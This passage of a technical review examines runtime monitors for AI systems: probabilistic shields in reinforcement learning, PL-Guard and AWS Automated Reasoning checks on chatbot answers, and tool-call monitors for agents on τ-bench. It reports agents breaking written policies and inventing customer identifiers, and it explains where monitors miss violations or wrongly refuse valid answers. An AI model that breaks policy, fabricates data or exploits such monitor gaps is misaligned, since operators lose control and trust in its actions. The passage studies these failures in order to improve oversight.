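| Racing, winding track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that, with noisy sensors, the agent with the circuit shield committed 51.3% fewer violations than the unshielded agent and 24.5% fewer than the agent with the rejecting shield, and earned slightly more reward than either. These percentages don't quite match the paper's table, where average violation scores of 0.78 (unshielded), 0.55 (rejecting shield) and 0.33 (circuit shield) would mean reductions of 58% and 41%. The circuit shield came close to eliminating violations only in the easier version of *Stars*, and its violation score was above 0.5 in both versions of *Pacman*.

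The rejecting shield needs definite facts, so Yang and colleagues rounded each sensor reading to yes or no. The shield then treated a cell with a 60% chance of fire as certainly on fire, which leads to false refusals, and a cell with a 40% chance as empty, which leads to missed violations.

Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding is harmful even when the sensors are more than 99% accurate. Rounding can cause harm, but it explains little of the difference in the table, because the circuit shield's advantage was just as large with perfect sensors, which need no rounding. Most of that advantage came from *Car Racing*, where the sensors detect grass but not the car's momentum. There, the rejecting shield enforced an incomplete rule as if it were certain, and with perfect sensors it caused more violations than having no shield. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to take slightly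 unsafe actions to learn when its sensors miss something important.

Rounding can also work well if the result satisfies the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses a circuit to find the most probable state that is logically possible, then blocks every action that this state rules out. Suppose a sudoku cell holds a 1 with probability 0.4, a 7 with probability 0.35 and a 4 with probability 0.25. Rounding each statement separately would leave the cell empty, because each probability is below 0.5, whereas the most probable consistent state has a 1 in it.

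On 16 puzzle tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of their agent's training episodes contained a violation, compared with 5.9% to 98.2% for Yang and colleagues' method. Their agent learns to read the state from feedback on whether its moves broke the rules, so it has to break some rules first. It can still break a rule whenever the most probable state is not the real one.

### What looking further ahead costs

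The programs above check only the next step. Yang and colleagues extended the *Pacman* program to look for crashes up to four steps ahead, which requires sensors for more distant cells.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation | Evaluation | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.65 | 0.85 |
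| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | not reported | not reported |

These measurements are the best evidence on whether the approach is tractable. Evaluation took 73 to 86 microseconds per unit of circuit size throughout, so query time is linear in circuit size. However, the circuit grew more than 3,000-fold in three steps. It was still far smaller than a list of all possible worlds, because 40 yes-or-no sensors have about a trillion combinations.

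Evaluating the four-step circuit once took longer than compiling it. If training needs one evaluation per training step, 600,000 training steps would take under two hours with a one-step circuit, 4.6 days with a three-step circuit and 190 days with a four-step circuit.

A rule against crashing in the next step allows everything that a rule against crashing in the next three steps allows, and more. The one-step rule is therefore a liberal approximation of the three-step rule. It misses later harm, so it can rate a move as perfectly safe even if that move leads into a dead end with a ghost close behind, just as the one-step check on the cliff track permitted a fatal run. Looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations by 30%, and about two thirds of this improvement came from adding the second step.

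The longer programs are approximations too. The two-step program treats every cell a ghost could reach as occupied, which makes it too strict. It also models the agent as standing still after its first move, so it can miss both an escape and a later move into danger.

Probabilistic circuits run poorly on graphics processors because their connections are irregular. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranges them into layers, which makes evaluation faster by several orders of magnitude. Each extra step in the *Pacman* test made the circuit between 8 and 45 times larger, so a thousandfold speed-up would allow only two or three more steps.

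### Learning the safety of a whole manoeuvre

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) assesses safety over more than one step without enlarging the circuit. The agent chooses between options, which are sequences of actions such as "drive north to the next intersection". The safety of an option is the probability that every step in it is safe. The one-step circuit still rates each step, and a separate estimator, the safety critic, learns from experience how those ratings combine.

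Let $V(s)$ be the safety of completing an option from state $s$, $p(s,a)$ the circuit's rating of the next action, and $\beta(s')$ the probability that the option ends in the next state $s'$. Then

$$V(s) = E\bigl[\,p(s,a)\,\bigl(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,V(s')\bigr)\bigr].$$

Suppose an option takes three steps, and there is an 80% chance that a pedestrian is standing where the third step ends. The steps have safety ratings of 1, 1 and 0.2. A one-step shield rates the start as perfectly safe, although the whole option has a safety of only 0.2.

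If the critic starts with an estimate of 0.5 everywhere and replaces each estimate completely, the first run corrects the estimate for the third step. The second run carries the 0.2 back to the second step, and the third run carries it back to the start. Ascari and colleagues prove that if an option always ends within $N$ steps, applying the equation to every state $N$ times gives the correct values. The critic doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it estimates the correct values from observed steps. The shield then reweights options as Yang and colleagues reweight actions.

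The experiments used a simulated city and ten random seeds. On the larger map, the agent had to make a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3, so braking at the last moment could fail. Some agents used a critic trained beforehand, and others trained the critic while learning the task.

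On the smaller map, the option shield with a pretrained critic led to 98% fewer violations than a one-step logic shield. With a critic trained during the run, it led to 75% fewer. All the methods tested there learned an optimal or nearly optimal policy. On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The agent with the option shield reached it with almost no violations when the critic was pretrained. With a critic trained during the run, it had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent using the same options. On the smaller map, 100,000 training steps with the option shield took 111 seconds with the pretrained neural critic and 193 seconds with the critic trained during the run, compared with 126 seconds for the one-step shield.

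The 75% figure is more relevant for an agent that has to learn in the real world, because pretraining also requires experience of the options. Ascari and colleagues supplied the options by hand and assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so they didn't test the uncertain readings that probabilistic shields were designed for. Because the shield acts only when the agent chooses an option, it can't intervene if a pedestrian steps out halfway through that option.

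### The same method for chatbot answers

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies ProbLog to a language model's answers. A second copy of the model estimates the probability of facts such as "the request asks for help with fraud" and "the answer refuses". ProbLog combines these probabilities using rules written from a safety policy. If the probability of a harmful answer exceeds 0.5 under any one rule, the system prompts the model to refuse or rewrite. If the probability of a needless refusal exceeds 0.5 instead, it prompts the model to answer.

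On a benchmark of 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, the system reduced harmful answers from 22.0% of the unsafe requests to 0.5% (one request), but it wrongly refused or restricted 14.4% of the safe requests. When a language model judged each answer against the written policy instead, 6.0% of the unsafe requests got harmful answers and 5.2% of the safe requests were wrongly refused or restricted. Both methods took about half a minute per request.

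The ProbLog system missed 11 fewer violations than the language-model judge but made 23 more false refusals. On this mix of requests, it is the better choice if a missed violation is more than about twice as harmful as a false refusal. If only 1% of requests were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, a missed violation would have to be more than about 166 times as harmful.

The probabilities are the weak point, because nobody has calibrated them against how often the facts are true. In one case, a user asked how to get another person's official record. The model assigned a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the answer was. ProbLog multiplied them to get 0.006, and the system allowed the answer. Chatterji and colleagues say the logic was correct but its input facts were wrong. They also consider the answer, which sent the user to the relevant government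 office, arguably safe.

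## Amazon's checks of chatbot answers against written policies

Automated Reasoning checks, a publicly available service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tests whether a chatbot's answer about a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund terms, is correct. The policy serves as the constraint. Like PL-Guard, whose results were only as reliable as the probabilities it got from a language model, the service depends on language models. It uses three of them to translate each answer into logic separately, then compares the results.

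*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first documented the method, and An, Bayless and colleagues published a fuller version under the same title in 2026. Nearly all the authors work for AWS, so the results below are AWS's measurements of its own product. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but doesn't block answers, and the customer's application decides whether to show them. In December 2026, AWS previewed a service that applies automated reasoning to agents that take actions, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*.

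### From a policy document to rules

The offline stage compiles the policy once, in four steps.

1. A program splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that have a logical meaning and writes them as variables and rules. For example, "the admission fee in the low season is 75% of the regular admission fee" becomes a rule that if `isLowSeason` is true, `admissionFee` equals 0.75 times `baseFee`. Each variable also gets a description in English.
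2. If a rule is malformed, the program returns it to the model with the error, and the model repairs it.
3. The program merges the passages. It compares the variables numerically by meaning, unifies those that seem to mean the same thing, and renames any that share a name but differ in meaning. It then drops duplicate rules.
4. People check the result. This step is optional.

A program warns the checkers about contradictory rules and unused variables. They can read the rules in logic or in English sentences built from fixed templates, which avoids the risk of a language model misdescribing a rule. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have a solver generate cases directly from the rules. The generated cases involve no translation, so if a checker disagrees with a result, the rules must be wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a report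 that links every rule to the statements in the document that support it.

An and colleagues ran the first three steps on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. They say that reading every rule carefully gives strong assurance but is hard when many complex rules interact.

### From an answer to a verdict

The online stage runs for every answer. Each of the three language models translates the question and answer into premises and a claim, using the policy's variables. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the claim that entry is allowed.

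An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold, then compares the translations by meaning. For premises $P$ and a claim $C$, the confidence score is the share of the translations $T_1, \dots, T_k$ that support "if $P$, then $C$":

$$\text{confidence}(P, C) = \frac{\bigl|\{i : T_i \models (P \rightarrow C) \text{ and } T_i \not\models \neg P\}\bigr|}{k}.$$

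The symbol $\models$ means "implies". The second condition leaves out translations that contradict $P$, because a contradiction implies every claim. By default, all three translations must agree. If two models write "entry is not allowed" and the third writes "entry is allowed", the two claims score 2/3 and 1/3, and neither passes.

If a claim passes, the solver tests it against the policy by searching for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false, and for another in which the rules, premises and claim all hold. The service then reports one of seven findings. The examples come from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, and most concern a rule that employees get parental leave after a year of service.

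| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the policy and the premises | "You qualify, since you've worked here for 18 months" |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | "You qualify", after only 3 months |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "You qualify", after 2 years, when the policy also requires a form |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy or each other | An employee who is both full-time and part-time |
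| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree too much | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the content | A question about the weather |
| Too complex | The text is too long or complicated to process | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |

The possible worlds are all the cases that fit both the policy and the premises. A valid claim is true in every such world, an invalid claim in none, and a satisfiable claim in some but not all. $L(W)$ and $U(W)$ define the same three regions, so the solver works as a three-way gate. If no worlds remain, every claim would count as valid, so "impossible" needs to be a separate finding.

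As AWS states in its documentation, the solver's verdict is sound relative to the rules and the translation, but the translation may contain errors. The verdict also covers only what the models translated. In an AWS example, a student says that a fake doctor's note entitles them to hand in homework late. This statement might pass as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the application has to check for that warning.

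### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's pricing policy. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Credits are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 each, and are sold in lots of five. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the visitor's final spending.

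A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the chatbot is right:

- The low-season fee is $37.50, and the 40% discount reduces it to $22.50.
- The processing fee brings it to $32.50.
- Tax brings it to $35.75, which is 35 cents too much.

With credits, the discount is smaller but the visit costs less:

- The 25% discount reduces $37.50 to $28.125, and the processing fee brings it to $38.125.
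- Fifteen credits cover $15 of this and cost $9. The visitor pays the other $23.125 in cash.
- The total spent is $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, which leaves 6 cents.

Two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid. Both calculated the $35.75 correctly, but dismissed credits because credits lower the discount, without working out the resulting price. The service reported "satisfiable" and returned one case with 15 credits in which the visitor gets in and one with no credits in which the visitor doesn't.

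The example also shows how the service can refuse a correct answer. Suppose the chatbot had said "Yes, $35.40 is enough." The case with no credits would still fit the policy and the premises, so "entry is allowed" wouldn't follow from them. The finding would again be "satisfiable". The answer would have to mention the condition to pass, as in "Yes, if you buy 15 credits."

### The main test

An and colleagues based their main test on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about written documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 incorrect ones, and made most of the incorrect ones by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or swapping yes and no. Because language models vary from run to run, the service judged each item three times, making 1,689 decisions in total. No human checked the rules that the offline stage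 produced. The altered dataset is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

In the table, recall is the share of correct answers that a method approved.

| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Incorrect answers approved, of 558 | "Soundness" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
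| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Language-model judge, three unanimous votes | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| Language-model judge, extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% |

The language-model judge reads the document and the answer and gives a verdict directly. SelfCheckGPT checks whether an answer is consistent with other answers that a model generates. LINC, like Amazon's service, translates text into logic, but it translates the background rules again for every question. It also takes a majority vote on the solver's verdicts instead of comparing the translations. LINC failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 5 for Amazon's service.

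Only Amazon's service and LINC reached the 99% target that An and colleagues set. That target allows at most 16 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. The service made 10, but it judged each item three times, so these could come from as few as four different answers.

Requiring three matching translations cut the wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If the models' mistakes were independent and each model approved 4.8% of incorrect answers, all three would approve about one in 9,000 incorrect answers. The measured rate was one in 56. Mistakes in the rules probably explain part of the difference, because all three models translate into the same policy variables and the solver applies the same rules to each translation. Comparing translations can't reveal a wrong rule. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett instead translate the logic back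 into English and then into logic again, and treat a match as evidence that the translation is faithful. Agreement among three models can also provide only evidence of this.

The extra translations account for little of the low recall, since the service made 962 false refusals with three translations and still made 814 with one. The unchecked rules are a likely cause of the others. The extracted rules made the language-model judge more cautious even without a solver. When An and colleagues gave it the rules instead of the document, its recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%, and its wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 in 1,566 decisions.

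### What "soundness" means here

In earlier sections, a monitor was sound for permissions if it never permitted a violation. An and colleagues use the word for a measured frequency:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{incorrect answers approved}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} = 99.4\%.$$

In the paper, "positive" means "valid", so an incorrect answer that the service approves is a "false positive". In this report's terms, it is a missed violation.

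A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, while one that approved everything would score 67% on this test because about two thirds of the answers are correct. Approving everything would score 99% if the chatbot were right 99% of the time, so soundness depends on how often the chatbot is wrong as well as on how well the checker works.

By the same counts, the service approved 10 of the 558 incorrect answers, or 1.8%. This rate describes the checker better because it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are incorrect. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 169 were correct, a precision of 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Precision matters to someone relying on a "valid" verdict, but it does depend on that share. With the same error rates, the checker's precision would be 98.7% for a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time and 89.3% for one that is wrong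 half the time.

An and colleagues chose their measure because customers who run thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval, which is a reasonable question for an operator planning for incidents. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score better on this measure by abstaining, and they also report recall.

AWS's advertising is less careful. AWS published *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* in 2025, and in 2026 it again advertised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. In the main test, only soundness was near 99%. The service detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Refusing everything would have given an accuracy of 33%.

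An and colleagues don't regard refusals as final. If every refusal were final, Amazon's service would be hard to justify on these counts. LINC does less total harm than the service if a missed violation is more than about 10 times as bad as a false refusal, and the judge with extended reasoning does less if the ratio is below about 12. At least one of them therefore does less harm than the service at any ratio, though the margins are narrow.

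### Revising refused answers

They respond to the low recall by arguing that a refused answer is a deferral. The chatbot can revise the answer using the service's feedback, or the application can pass the question to a person. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) similarly interprets the results to mean that businesses may at first reject many valid answers or hold them for human review.

An and colleagues tested revision by collecting customer policies from six businesses, having people check the rules, and letting a language model rewrite each refused answer. The share of answers that the service marked valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of rewriting, so more than half still had to be refused or passed to a person.

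How often revision makes an answer valid depends on the original finding. Within five rounds, 83.3% of the invalid answers became valid, as did 68.8% of the satisfiable ones, 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones. Satisfiable answers contributed most of the overall gain, since the service returns one case where the answer is true and one where it is false, and the chatbot can add the condition that separates them (buying credits, in the park example). For ambiguous and untranslatable answers, An and colleagues found it more effective to revise the policy's rules and variables.

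These percentages count answers that the service approved, whether or not they were correct. Repeated attempts also give an incorrect answer more chances to be approved. If each incorrect attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of approval, an answer that stayed incorrect through three revisions would be approved 7% of the time. The real figure could be lower because the feedback is supposed to correct the answer.

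An and colleagues have some evidence on this from the main dataset, using unchecked rules and allowing up to ten revisions. The share of approved answers rose from 10.5% to 23.6%. The unanimous language-model judge disagreed with about 43% of those approvals, but it had also rejected two thirds of the correct answers in the main test, so its disagreement is limited evidence that the approvals were wrong. The 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents provide a better check. Amazon's service eventually approved an answer to one of them, while the unanimous judge approved answers to nine and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

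### The airline study

An and colleagues also measured what human checking adds, using the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They compared the rules the offline stage produced with a version that a person had revised over several hours.

| Rules | Correct answers approved, of 44 | Incorrect answers approved, of 18 | "Soundness" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
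| Revised by a person | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Some of the problems came from the policy itself, which states that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but not whether this applies to those who travelled anyway. No translation method can settle that, so someone at the airline has to decide.

Other problems came from the translation. The policy opens with a rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions much later. The language model translated this rule without its exceptions. When a test question concerned a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding, one rule required a refund and another forbade it, so the service reported "impossible" and named the two rules. The contradiction made the mistake easy to find, and a person could then add the missing exception. If the model had left out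 the later rule altogether, the service would have enforced the wrong policy without warning.

The large gain in recall supports the view that unchecked rules cause many of the false refusals. The perfect soundness is weaker evidence, because the tests included only 18 incorrect answers, and approving none of them is compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of up to about 15%. The person who revised the rules also ran some of the tests while revising them, and only about a third of the tests were held back.

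### Delay and other limits

A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because each answer needs three calls to a language model. Compiling the policy in advance doesn't remove this delay, because every new answer needs its own translation. The wait may be acceptable in a written chat, but it is thousands of times longer than the checks on vehicles and robots described earlier.

An and colleagues also report that policies with numerical tables, cross-references or unstated assumptions are hard to translate without human help, that ambiguous pronouns or unclear time periods can produce wrong rules, and that checking a long policy by hand takes a lot of work before the service can be used. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced tools to automate part of this work. Byron Cook, one of the paper's authors, told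 Werner Vogels in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* that two of the biggest challenges are translating rules into logic correctly and getting groups of people to agree on what their rules mean.

An and colleagues also warn that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. Any such difference would affect the 1.8% figure most. Swapping yes and no usually produces a plain contradiction, which a solver catches easily once the translation is right. A chatbot is more likely to go wrong as it did with the park, by making a plausible calculation but overlooking one option, and the test does not measure how often the service would approve such answers.

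## Rule enforcement for tool-using language-model agents

An agent that books flights or issues refunds can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer, because its tool calls change real records. Many of its rules concern the order of actions, so a monitor must track what the agent has already done. Several research groups have tested such monitors on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent follows a written policy while it uses tools to read and change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, even if it broke the policy along the way. The studies below therefore also count compliant successes, in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

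### From a written rule to a check

The retail policy tells the agent to "always first confirm the user ID by email or name+zip". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforce rules like this one with a system called Agent-C. A developer writes each rule in a small formal language, and the system translates it into logic. For the tool that opens an order, the rule is roughly

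$$\forall t\,\bigl[\mathit{open}(t) \rightarrow \exists t' < t\,\bigl(\mathit{find}(t') \land \mathit{result}(t') = \mathit{owner}(t)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathit{open}(t)$ means the agent opens an order at step $t$, $\mathit{find}(t')$ means it looks up a customer by email at step $t'$, and $\mathit{owner}(t)$ is the customer who placed the order. The full version also requires the lookup to succeed and the order to exist.

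The check before each call has three steps.

1. The model proposes a call, and Agent-C reads any facts that the rules need from the database, such as the order's owner.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules.
3. If one would, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the model gets an error message that lists possible reasons.

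Suppose a customer asks about an order before giving an email address, and the agent immediately tries to open the order. The agent must look up the customer first, and a later lookup cannot satisfy that rule, so the solver finds no valid continuation and the call does not run. The same call passes once the agent has looked up the customer and the result matches the order's owner.

The formula is narrower than the policy's text. It accepts only a lookup by email, so without a second formula it would block a customer who had given a name and postcode, even though the policy allows this. It also covers only one tool, whereas the policy applies to "any task", so the developer needs a similar formula for every other tool that accesses customer data.

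Like the temporal-logic monitors described earlier, Agent-C blocks a call only when every continuation would break a rule. It therefore can't enforce rules that require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. If the agent stops too early, Agent-C only marks the session as ended in error.

Kamath and colleagues describe the checks as part of text generation. Agent-C can back up to the start of a rejected call and regenerate it from there if the model is open-weight, but it has to resend the whole prompt to a commercial model. For the small model Qwen3-8B, backing up reduced the output by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks, and raised the success rate by a few points.

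The Agent-C paper proves that every call the system lets through keeps the trace compliant, assuming that the functions for reading the database are correct and that no other program changes the data in the meantime. For rules that require the customer's consent, the agent has an extra tool that records an approval. The agent calls this tool itself, so the guarantee covers the recorded approval and not what the customer said.

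### Plans, code and access rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the agent makes any tool call. The model first writes a plan, a graph whose branches depend on what the tools return. The program verifier Dafny then checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the agent can't get stuck.

In one example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown any part of it. A draft plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if it was booked less than 24 hours ago. The verifier rejects this plan because it skips the flight check, and the model has to repair it. The model gets a limited number of retries, eight in the tests. If none of its plans passes in full, the agent uses the best partly verified one.

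Soteria also has a monitor that checks each call, because the agent may depart from the plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent consults the remaining steps of the plan. The planner can reuse verified plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. When it could do so, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a policy into a Python function and a list of conditions it must meet. Automatic tests and a program verifier check the function before deployment. While the agent runs, another language-model step fills in the function's inputs from the agent's data. The proof covers the function but not those inputs, so if the model misidentifies the user, a correct function can give a wrong verdict.

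*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates policies into Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. One model drafts the rules. Cedar's tools reject rules that contain syntax errors, contradict each other or have no effect, and a second model judges whether the remaining rules match the original text. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so to enforce the identity rule, the surrounding program would have to record the successful lookup and include it as a fact in each later request.

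| System | What it compiles | When it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | logical formulas | as the model writes each call | another program changes the data |
| Soteria | logical formulas and a plan | before the first call and before each call | a tool's description is wrong |
| VeriGuard | a Python function | before each action | a language model misreads the inputs |
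| Cedar translation | access rules | before each call | the surrounding program forgets an earlier step |

### Task success on τ-bench

A monitor is of little use if it keeps the agent from doing its job. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging results on this in *The Verifier Tax*. Their monitor is the language model that runs the agent, given a second prompt, rather than a compiled rule. Before each action, this prompt lists safety rules and asks the model to approve or reject the action. If the model rejects three proposals in a row, the third one runs anyway. The monitor intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks without breaking the rules.

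The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. The results from He et al. are for τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark with 114 retail tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the other rows.

| Monitor and model | Airline, no monitor | Airline, with monitor | Retail, no monitor | Retail, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 39.3% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
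| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 35.8% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | 38.0% | 42.8% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% | 43.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Language-model verifier, GLM-4-9B | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Language-model verifier, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

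Every run with Agent-C or Soteria followed the formal rules, largely because each monitor blocks any call that breaks its rules. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93% of retail runs and 70% of airline runs, and Qwen3-8B in 23% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. The perfect scores do not measure how often the agents broke the English policy, which can require more than the formal rules, as it did in the LEANGUARD tests.

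Some of the gain in compliant success comes from turning rule-breaking successes into compliant ones. In Soteria's tests, a Gemini 3 Flash agent with verified plans but no monitor completed 62% of airline tasks, but only 38% compliantly. With the monitor, it still completed 62%, all of them compliantly. Verifying the plans contributed much less than the monitor, adding two percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. He and colleagues nonetheless give verified plans much of the credit for Soteria's results.

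Soteria sometimes reduced task success. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a monitor completed 30.2% of tasks, including 11.6% of all tasks that it completed compliantly. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, which is fewer overall but an improvement if only compliant completions count.

These monitors add more overhead than the vehicle and robot monitors described earlier. Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B. Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much per customer-service task as an agent without a monitor, mainly because it makes a new plan whenever the customer replies. For Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, however, Soteria raised the success rate enough that the cost per compliant success fell from about $0.80 to $0.71. The language-model verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

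### Why the verifier study found so little safe success

Weak models alone do not explain the result. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models that Sah and colleagues tested, yet it completed 11.3% of retail tasks compliantly without any monitor. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of retail tasks, but Sah and colleagues' audit found a violation in every success. Their simulated customer also ran on a much smaller model than the one Kamath and colleagues used, which may have made the tasks harder. Harder tasks could explain a low success rate, but they do little to explain why every success broke a rule.

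Sah and colleagues mainly blame poor recovery, meaning that agents rarely find a compliant alternative after a rejection, but it plays a smaller role in their own data. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The rate was 13.1% for runs with tool errors but no rejection, and 7.7% for runs with both. The most striking result, a near-zero recovery rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, is based on only three safety rejections. Compliant success was also close to zero without the verifier, when there were no rejections to recover from.

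The audit found made-up or untraceable identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, yet the verifier intercepts 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the audit and the verifier applied different rules, and the prompts suggest that they did. The verifier had instructions to approve every search for a customer, whatever details the agent used, whereas the audit counted a search with invented details as a violation. Agent-C's rule also lets the search run, but then compares the result with the order's owner before the agent can open the order.

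The audit may also be stricter than the policy. Sah and colleagues present one airline run as an example of good recovery. The agent identifies the customer, the verifier blocks a refund that the policy forbids, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to a person. The run used GPT-OSS-20B with the policy verifier, and they report no compliant successes in 150 airline runs with that combination. Unless the example comes from a separate set of runs, the audit must have counted it as a violation.

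The mismatch between the rules the verifier enforced and those the audit applied is probably the main reason for the difference, with weaker models lowering success overall. Running the same audit on Agent-C's logs would test this. The study is still good evidence that a high interception rate can coexist with frequent violations, because the rate counts only violations the verifier's rules cover.

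### What happens after a block

Recovery after a blocked action matters more in other studies. A study by He and colleagues also tested three monitors that block actions without offering a verified plan. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 46.5% of retail tasks compliantly with no monitor, but only 29.8 to 38.6% with one of these three. The monitors made little difference on airline tasks.

Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses to a violation on a benchmark of attacks against agents. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over four types of attack. With no attack and no defence, the agent completed 61.7% of its tasks.

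| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Combining a block with an explanation therefore did not reduce task success. An explanation without a block was unsafe because the agent could go ahead anyway. A plain language-model judge with the same policy also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. VeriGuard's advantage in this test was that its compiled function interfered less with legitimate work.

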